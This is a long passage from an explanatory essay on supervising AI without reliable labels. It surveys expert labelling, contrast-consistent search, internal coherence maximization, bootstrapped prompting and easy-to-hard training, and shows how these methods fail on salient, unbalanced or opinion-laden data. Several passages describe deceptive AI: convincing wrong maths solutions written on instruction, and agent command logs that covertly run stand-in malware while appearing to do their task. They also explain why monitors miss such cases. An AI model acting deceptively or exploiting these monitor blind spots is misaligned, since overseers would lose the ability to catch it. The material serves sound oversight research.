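
No amount of unlabelled data shows whether to train a student on supervisor 1's labels or use the labels directly. The student can't represent *v*, so training it raises the error by 1 in world A, where supervisor 1 is right about *v*, and lowers the error by 3 in world B, where supervisor 1 gets *v* backwards.

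The best way to combine the supervisors also differs between the worlds. In world A, the student does best with a weight of 5/8 on supervisor 1 and 3/8 on supervisor 2, which gives an error of 2. In world B, the best weights are reversed. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds. Without correct answers, no method can guarantee an expected error closer to the best achievable one.

A single correct answer would settle it, since u/2 + v is never zero and has opposite signs in the two worlds. In practice there are more than two possibilities and expert labels contain noise, so the developer has to average over several. For a method that Li and Cai analyse, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

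s² · d / n

where *n* is the number of randomly chosen expert labels, s² is a limit on their average squared size and *d* is at most the number of supervisors minus one. In the two-world example with noiseless labels, s² is 2.25 and *d* is 1, so 100 expert labels bring the limit down to about 0.02. The number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between and not on how large the student is. That makes this a cheap use of expert time compared with training a model on expert labels alone.

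Having experts label a random sample can still miss rare cases. If a type of vulnerability occurs in one patch out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 patches has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and the labels then can't show which supervisor handles it better.

The results also apply only to squared error and to students that learn linearly. This includes training only a model's last layer on top of fixed features, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments, and they leave open how often, among real supervisors, a more accurate one is a worse teacher. Still, the company could test its candidate supervisors by training a student on each one's labels and comparing the students, rather than the supervisors, on a few expert-labelled patches.

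### Expert labels for Google's ads

Google uses selective expert labelling to detect ads that break its rules. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) explains the method with clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. A language model first labels a large set of ads from a written description of clickbait. Software then groups similar ads within each label and finds where groups with different labels overlap. It picks pairs of similar ads with different labels from these overlaps for experts to judge. Some of the experts' labels go into training and the rest into testing. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

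Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, for an easier and a harder task. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When both answers are equally common, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8.

| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
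|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a lot with only about 250 to 450 training examples, while the smaller one barely improved. Perhaps the larger model already encoded more information about what makes an ad misleading, while the smaller one still had to learn it, but two models are too few to be sure.

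The experiments cut the training data by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. They also replaced crowd workers with experts and random ads with carefully chosen ones at the same time. They did not include a model trained on expert labels for random ads, so we cannot tell how much the choice of ads contributed.

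The method clearly helped find rare violations. About 40% of the ads it chose broke the rules, compared with about 5% in the crowd workers' data. If the company could find vulnerable patches at the same rate, 500 hour-long reviews would cover 200 of them instead of ten. But the method finds borderline cases by looking for similar items with different labels, and a subtle vulnerability may look just like the secure code around it.

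Krause and Chang report that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. The researchers who judged AI safety proposals had an estimated 77% agreement on the filtered labels, which corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.54 if both answers are equally common. A few hundred labels of that quality might not be enough, however carefully a developer chose the proposals.

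## Eliciting answers with no human labels

If even experts misjudge the subtlest patches, the company could do without human labels. Unsupervised elicitation uses only the model's own judgements and treats a judgement as more likely to be right if it fits with the others.

The simplest method is to sample many answers to the same question from a model and reward it for agreeing with the most common one, as in some of the methods that *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) compares. This helps only on questions where the most common answer is right. Other methods also use the relations between different statements.

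### Contrast-consistent search

The forerunner of these methods is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It ignores what the model writes and reads its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each yes-or-no question becomes two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". A probe, which is a small classifier, turns the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

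loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's didn't fall. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the researchers scored both readings and kept the better one.

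Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can also satisfy this loss. For any feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, the loss is exactly zero if the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

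The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. In the experiments, training often did find them. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews. The probe then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

### How internal coherence maximization works

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a requirement that the labels should help the model predict one another. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

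U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label, true or false. P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to that label when all the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The sum of the logarithms is the labels' mutual predictability. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α weights predictability relative to contradictions. The researchers started with an α of 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels.

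Their own illustration has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking the unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and claims 3 and 4 can't both be true either. The table scores four ways of labelling the claims, using invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 1.

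| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 60% | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, true, true, false | 20% | 0 | −6.44 |

The last row has no contradictions, but it treats both honesty and cheating on tests as acceptable, a combination to which the model assigns low probability. Labeling everything true is very predictable and would score highest if contradictions carried no penalty. When the researchers removed the consistency checks, the search almost always collapsed this way on one dataset but rarely on another.

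With 256 claims there are about 10⁷⁷ possible sets of labels, far too many to compare, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to eight examples and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks an example, usually a new one, and gives it the label the model finds more probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
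4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T).
5. It lowers T and returns to step 2.

The temperature, T, falls from 10 towards 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 10 and a 0.7% chance when T is 1. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from a bad start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. After the search, the model trains on the resulting labels.

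### Results against ground truth and crowd labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models that had no training beyond pretraining. The models judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), checked solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and decided which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives accuracy in percent after training on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, with a contrast-consistent probe for comparison.

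| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Crowd workers | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Contrast-consistent probe | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |

ICM came within about a point of ground truth on two tasks and beat the crowd workers on the third. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the TruthfulQA result wasn't fully unsupervised. The consistency rule for that dataset used the correct labels, because it required answers to the same question to have matching labels whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, these three must be either all true or all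 false, so if the model can recognize that London is a capital, the labels for Rome and Moscow follow.

The researchers also tested ICM on a commercial model, using ICM's labels to train a reward model and then using that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. After 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning each, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, scored both assistants.

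How human labels compared with ICM's depended on how many there were. Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat those trained on 512 human labels, by 6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 5,000 human labels, the human-labelled reward models did better than ICM's for Sonnet and slightly worse for Haiku. The company can afford about 500 hour-long reviews, which is close to the 512 labels in the first comparison. But its task is closer to code than to chat, and code was one of ICM's weaker areas.

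### Guessing an author's gender

To imitate a future in which people can't provide good labels, the researchers needed a task at which models were already much better than people. They gave models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The blog dataset records each author's gender, so they could still score the answers. They wanted to measure how much of this existing ability each method could elicit, not to improve it.

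Five paid annotators labelled the pairs, and human labels were about 60% accurate on the test set. The model reached 79.7% accuracy with ICM's labels, compared with 80.5% with ground truth, and did much worse with the human labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues later found less to elicit than this suggests. In their tests, the model scored about 75% with no labels, compared with the roughly 65% originally reported, and about 78% with ground truth. That leaves a gap of three points instead of 15. They don't know why their results differ, but they suspect the wording and layout of the prompts. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word.

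They also had trouble reproducing ICM, and other researchers told them of similar problems. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of its gender labels rose to about 65% and then fell to 60%. On Alpaca, accuracy reached about 75% but fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer with no correct labels couldn't see accuracy falling, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

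### Bootstrapped prompting and the cost of the search

ICM typically needs two to four iterations per example (on average, 2.0 on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K), and each iteration recalculates the probability of every label assigned so far. Labelling 256 examples at two iterations each therefore takes about 65,000 runs of the model (256 × 2 × 128), and twice as many examples would take four times as many runs. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 processors to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model.

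All the labelled examples also have to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. For Alpaca that meant at most 160 examples. If a patch and its surrounding code took up 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a window of 128,000 tokens would hold only 25 patches. A variant of ICM removes this limit by dividing the data into groups, training a copy of the model on all but one group, and using that copy to relabel the remaining group, but it requires repeated training.

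Bootstrapped prompting is a much simpler way to get similar accuracy. The model first labels a random batch of examples with nothing else in the prompt. It then labels a second batch with eight of those examples in the prompt, four labelled true and four labelled false. The second batch supplies 128 examples for the prompt that produces the final answers. Between rounds, researchers can also remove contradictions by keeping whichever label the model is more confident about.

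With that correction, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap between an untrained model with an empty prompt and one with many correctly labelled examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the bootstrapped labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes.

Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap by themselves. These examples contain no information about which answers are right, but they show the model the type of question and the form of the answer. Much of the apparent effect of self-supervision on these datasets therefore came from making the task clear. As Shrivastava and colleagues put it, close agreement with ground truth on them is "not a very high bar".

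The simple unsupervised methods also stopped matching ground truth when the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. The extra data added around ten points of accuracy with correct labels, but the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the model learning something new from a large set of correct labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM at this size.

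### The poems about the sun

In another experiment, ICM's developers decided that they preferred poems that mention the sun, then tested whether the method could pick the poems they liked. It did no better than chance. Anthropic says the method's two main limitations are this inability to elicit a skill or concept that isn't already salient to the pretrained model and the trouble with long inputs.

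No amount of searching would have helped, because the calculation uses no information about the person's taste. Someone who disliked the sun would have supplied the same poems and received the same labels. Whatever those labels were, their accuracy for the two people would add up to 100%. A few labelled examples would have been enough to tell the two tastes apart.

ICM finds labels that fit the model's existing concept of the task. Wording the prompt as a question about whether a patch is secure can help, since it at least points to the right subject. But the model may also have a clear concept of code that looks professional, or that a reviewer would approve, and labels based on either concept could be just as consistent and just as predictable from one another. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly warn that these techniques may fail when a false human belief is both consistent and salient.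 *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods did significantly worse on datasets designed to be more like real use.

Results on moral judgements suggest that some concepts are more salient to models than others. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four open models. For Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral questions, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. The smaller gain could mean that the models have a weaker grasp of the utilitarian concept or that the questions are harder, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

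### A theory of coherence

Why should consistency lead to accuracy at all? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several of these methods pursue nearly the same objective, which they call coherence:

coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM predicts each label from all the others, whereas this formula uses only the earlier ones. Coherence under this formula is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set of answers.

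Suppose a model is asked which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. It gives mayonnaise on both a 30% probability and splits the other 70% equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on burgers, with ketchup or something else on fries. Taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries, by 35% to 30% in each case. But the combination of mustard and ketchup has only a 17.5% probability, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer.

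Debate is an exact instance of coherence optimization when the two sides keep revising their arguments in reply to each other. Bootstrapping approximates coherence optimization, and ICM is closely related to it.

The theory treats coherence as a guard against overfitting. A coherent set of answers has a short description, because the model can predict most of it. If the description takes *b* bits and *N* randomly chosen questions have correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

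√[(2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labelled questions and a δ of 5%, answers that take 100 bits to describe could be up to 32 percentage points less accurate overall than on the labelled questions. For answers that take 20 bits, the limit is 15 points.

This guarantee depends on having labels. To explain why methods without labels work, Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining has already supplied the supervision, since a model trained on a vast amount of text assigns low probability to most false answers. They also prove that a pretrained model is the best available starting point in a certain worst case. But they only conjecture that optimizing coherence alone is equivalent to fitting labels and penalizing complexity, and they haven't compared coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting.

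One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. The reply is that such a theory would conflict with the rest of what the model has learned. This is reasonable for beliefs that the training text mostly contradicts, but it helps less with a mistake that most of the text shares, or with a new kind of vulnerability that the text hardly covers.

In a small experiment, the method raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9% during those rounds. Pushing too hard for coherence sometimes made the text unnatural or left the model stuck on a narrow set of poor answers.

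Another of their experiments is closer to oversight. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to math problems and, when instructed, convincing wrong ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the wrong solutions higher probabilities when it read each one alone. But when the researchers measured how well solutions to about five related problems predicted one another, the honest ones scored higher. The deception was artificial, so it is unclear whether this method would catch a model that had learned to deceive in training.

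### Predicting the opinions of different groups

Some questions have no single right answer, only the answers that a particular group would give. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to label survey questions as people in a given country, or supporters of a given US party, would answer them. The model then predicted the group's answers to new questions, with these labelled questions as examples in its prompt. It was right 71.7% of the time on a survey of 13 countries and 81.9% on a survey of Americans, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples used the groups' real majority answers.

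To test whether coherence mattered beyond accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed some of ICM's labels while keeping the share of correct ones the same. The less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both surveys, and on the country survey they did no better than an empty prompt. ICM's developers had found the same thing on their own datasets.

This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong result, in which a student easily overcame random errors. But in that experiment the student trained on the labels, and the systematic errors came from a different, smaller model. Here the labels are examples in a prompt and come from the model's own idea of the group. Even wrong labels may help convey that idea, while random changes obscure it.

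The method helped less for groups the model represented poorly. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. For each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues then fixed the correct answers to four questions and ran the search again. They chose the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the other labels. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 percentage points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. The gains for Britain and Indonesia were smaller.

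Each search took four to six hours, and retrying the three worst results was likely to produce some improvement by chance. But the comparison with random questions suggests that a few correct labels can help a lot when they are for the questions the model is least sure of. The company could likewise use its hour-long reviews on the cases where the model is least sure, though, as with uncertainty sampling, this would miss the model's confident mistakes.

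## Training on easy tasks, and tests that make elicitation fail

Some patches are easy to judge. If a short patch writes a password into the code, an engineer can label it correctly in three minutes. The company could buy labels only for easy patches, train a model on them and hope that it also judges the difficult patches correctly. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It differs from weak-to-strong generalization, in which the labels cover the hard cases but contain mistakes.

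### From third-grade science to college exams

The early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using four datasets that ranged from grade-school science to college mathematics and physics. They measured the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

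SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" is the accuracy of a model trained on easy questions, "hard" is that of a model trained on hard questions, and "untrained" is that of a model given no examples. If the untrained model scores 50%, the one trained on hard questions 60% and the one trained on easy questions 58%, the SGR is 80%.

For Llama-2 70B with eight or ten examples in its prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% across six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. It fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

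When labels for hard questions cost twice as much as labels for easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave higher accuracy on hard questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, because ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. They also tried trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was getting more from the examples than just the format. But they needed correct answers to score the models, so they could only test questions that people can answer. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

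### Training a judge on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model both to write solutions and to evaluate them, on the theory that evaluating is easier. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. The evaluator learned from labelled solutions at levels 1 to 3, then scored solutions at levels 4 and 5.

One use of these scores is weighted voting, which picks the answer with the highest total score. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem, of which seven give the answer 12, with an average score of 0.2, and three give 15, with an average score of 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 2.4 to 1.4. Using the evaluator and 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test of all five levels.

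The evaluator can also supply rewards for training. Training with these rewards raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best of 33.0%, which used labels from every level. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which means the model solved about three more problems out of roughly 260.

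The evidence from programming is better. An evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose one of the 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter model had written for each task. Its choices raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from zero to 3%. The company could similarly train an evaluator on easy patches and use it to choose among several versions of a difficult patch.

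### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They measured how difficult questions are for models, using published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Their method comes from educational testing, where it estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

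P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one that is two units better is right 88% of the time.

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. On a broad set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but their performance fell quickly from the sixth group onwards. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones.

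Human ratings of difficulty were mostly only weakly related to these estimates. The hardest group for models included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest included a postgraduate question about depositing thin films.

This may partly reconcile the two studies. If a developer labels questions that are easy for people, some of them will be hard for models, so the training set covers a wider range of model difficulty than it seems to. That helps the company, which cares about how long an engineer takes to judge a patch. The studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, and the two can be equally good when neither improves the model much. Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original, which had already learned to follow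 instructions, so fine-tuning on a narrow set could more easily make it worse.

How well training on easy problems transfers to harder ones also depends on the training method. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic word problems with one to five steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems with 11 to 18 steps from 44% to 87%, and a one-billion-parameter model's from 3% to 27%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions transferred less well, and it sometimes made models worse on two of the three types of problem. Presenting the problems in order of difficulty made no consistent difference.

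A longer problem of the same kind is still a fairly easy test of generalization. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most training methods, though not plain fine-tuning, improved performance on harder versions of a task, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. The company's difficult patches may well differ from its easy ones in form as well as length.

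### A harder test for elicitation methods

Canavan and colleagues tested easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels on the same tasks. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for both. In those datasets, truth is often the most salient feature (the one a model picks out most readily), true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties.

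The experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training. Some methods put examples in the prompt, and others trained a probe on the model's activations.

| Method | Labels it uses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | None | Baseline |
| Prompt with randomly labelled examples | Random | Baseline |
| Probe with random weights | None | Baseline |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own | No-label method |
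| Contrast-consistent search | None | No-label method |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | No-label method |
| Easy-to-hard probe | True labels for an easier task | Easy-to-hard method |
| Prompt with correctly labelled examples | True labels for the same task | Ceiling |
| Supervised probe | True labels for the same task | Ceiling |

PCA uses the same paired statements as contrast-consistent search and finds the direction in which the difference between each pair's activations varies most across the dataset. The easy-to-hard probe learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

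The no-label probes had some help from labels, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which of a probe's two outputs meant "true", as in the original work on contrast-consistent search.

### Features more salient than truth

For the first challenge, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another, one solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, one solution was written in the past or future tense. None of these features was related to which solution was correct.

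The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than five points, and a change of tense by no more than two. A method that is normally right 80% of the time would lose ten points if it followed the professor on a third of the problems, because it would be right on only half of those.

The second test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the researchers asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When they asked whether it was factually correct, this was still true of every method except combinations of PCA probes.

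The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, the answers from every no-label and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

### Why a question about facts can get a political answer

Without labels, only the wording of the prompt indicates which feature the developer wants. Suppose political leaning shifts a model's activations by plus or minus three units, while truth shifts them by plus or minus one unit in a different direction. The variances are 9 and 1, so the top PCA component tracks political leaning. Asking about facts might double the shift for truth to two units, but its variance would be 4, still less than 9.

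Farquhar and colleagues proved that contrast-consistent search doesn't inherently favor truth either. They also added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Many of the probes then predicted the added word perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance.

Bootstrapped prompting could also go wrong if the model's first labels depend partly on politics. The next prompt would then contain examples that make politics look like the task, and the next labels might depend on politics even more.

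Labels for an easier task should help, but they can only rule out features that appear in that task. For example, statements about which number is larger have no political leaning, so a probe that responds to both truth and politics would fit their labels perfectly, and training would not discourage it from responding to politics later.

### When nearly every example is safe

The second challenge is the most similar to the company's patches. Each example was a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the malicious examples, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do its assigned task. Either 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe.

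Probes such as contrast-consistent search have a problem with unbalanced data. Each sequence appears once with "Yes, this is suspicious" and once with "No". To remove the difference between the two words, the method subtracts each group's average activation from the activations in that group. But if every sequence is safe, every "No" is true and every "Yes" is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between truth and falsehood.

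Suppose truth adds 1 to an activation and falsehood subtracts 1. In balanced data, the "No" group has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If 99% of the sequences are safe, the mean is 0.98 and the variance is about 0.04. Truth then contributes about a twenty-fifth as much variance as before, so another feature, such as command length, can more easily dominate.

The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. With the 8-billion-parameter model and balanced data, contrast-consistent search reached 0.75. When the training data was 99% or 100% safe, the only score above 0.75 was 0.87, from the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model. That probe, which did not use the unbalanced data, scored 0.67 on the smaller model.

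Summarizing their work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) say scores were already low on balanced data, and attribute this to salient features such as length.

The results on mathematics only partly fit the explanation about averages. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But both did at least as well as with balanced data when all the solutions were incorrect, which surprised the researchers.

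Even a mediocre ranking could help the company decide which patches to review. Suppose the scores of secure and vulnerable patches follow bell curves of equal width, and the engineers spend their 500 hours on the 500 patches that look most suspicious. Those patches would include about 47 of the 200 vulnerable ones with a ranking score of 0.75 and about 89 with a score of 0.87, compared with ten in a random sample of the same size. But even at 0.87, more than half of the vulnerable patches would go unreviewed, and subtle vulnerabilities are probably harder to rank than commands that download malware.

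### Confidence about questions with no factual answer

The third challenge mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

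where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for those on politics, Var for variance and μ for the average. If solutions score 1 or −1 equally often and every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If opinions also score 1 or −1 equally often, it is 50%.

Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. But relative confidence stayed below 60% for all the no-label and easy-to-hard methods, so their confidence was about as high on opinions as on arithmetic. The supervised probe, which was trained on true labels for the solutions and a target of 0.5 for the opinions, did well on both measures.

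The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search learned to separate mathematics from politics. This separation gives a low relative confidence because the two averages are far apart. Bootstrapped prompting judged the mathematics well but ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

Overconfidence like this would undermine the plan to let a model label what it is sure of and send the rest to experts. Some disagreements in research are about what matters most, and a model could answer these questions with high confidence, so no expert would see them.

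### Combining predictors and combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combines many probes in case one of them tracks the truth. They summed the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or successive PCA directions. In one version, they reversed a probe's answers before adding it if it disagreed with the current combination on at least half of the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but if most of them respond to politics, the combination probably will too.

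The second remedy mixes in labels from the easy task. One version trains a single probe to be consistent on the hard examples and correct on the easy ones. Another also uses the first remedy, combining probes but giving more weight to those that rank the easy examples well. A probe with a ranking score of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. This weighting doesn't help if the probe that works well on number comparisons works poorly on political statements.

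The improvement was partial. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods to favour facts over politics on the PolitiFact statements, but they didn't solve the equivalent problem with news comments. With mostly safe command sequences, none of the new methods scored above 0.75, so the plain easy-to-hard probe on the larger model beat them all. In the third test, none of the new methods had a relative confidence above 60%.

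These results come from models that are fairly small by current standards. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter model for the salience tests and the unbalanced mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter model for the political opinions, and both for the commands. The models had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. If a model worked through a problem first, the correctness of a solution might be much more salient to it than a professor's opinion. The study also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods, and replaced internal coherence maximization with bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute. The researchers admit that mixing arithmetic with political opinions is artificial.

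### Failures that nobody notices

In all these tests, the researchers found the failure by comparing the answers with true labels. A developer without true labels would see nothing wrong. Labels that follow political leaning can be consistent, predictable from one another and confident, which are the properties these methods look for. A standard benchmark with no competing feature wouldn't reveal the problem either. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where the first sign of failure might be a catastrophe.

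Easy-to-hard training has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who rely on it for research they can't judge have to predict how the training will generalize, because they can't measure it directly.

Running a method twice can sometimes expose a problem without any labels. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with random words, probes that differed only in their starting values predicted different things. But in their experiment with Alice's opinion, the probes consistently learned her opinion, so repeated runs would have agreed and still been wrong.

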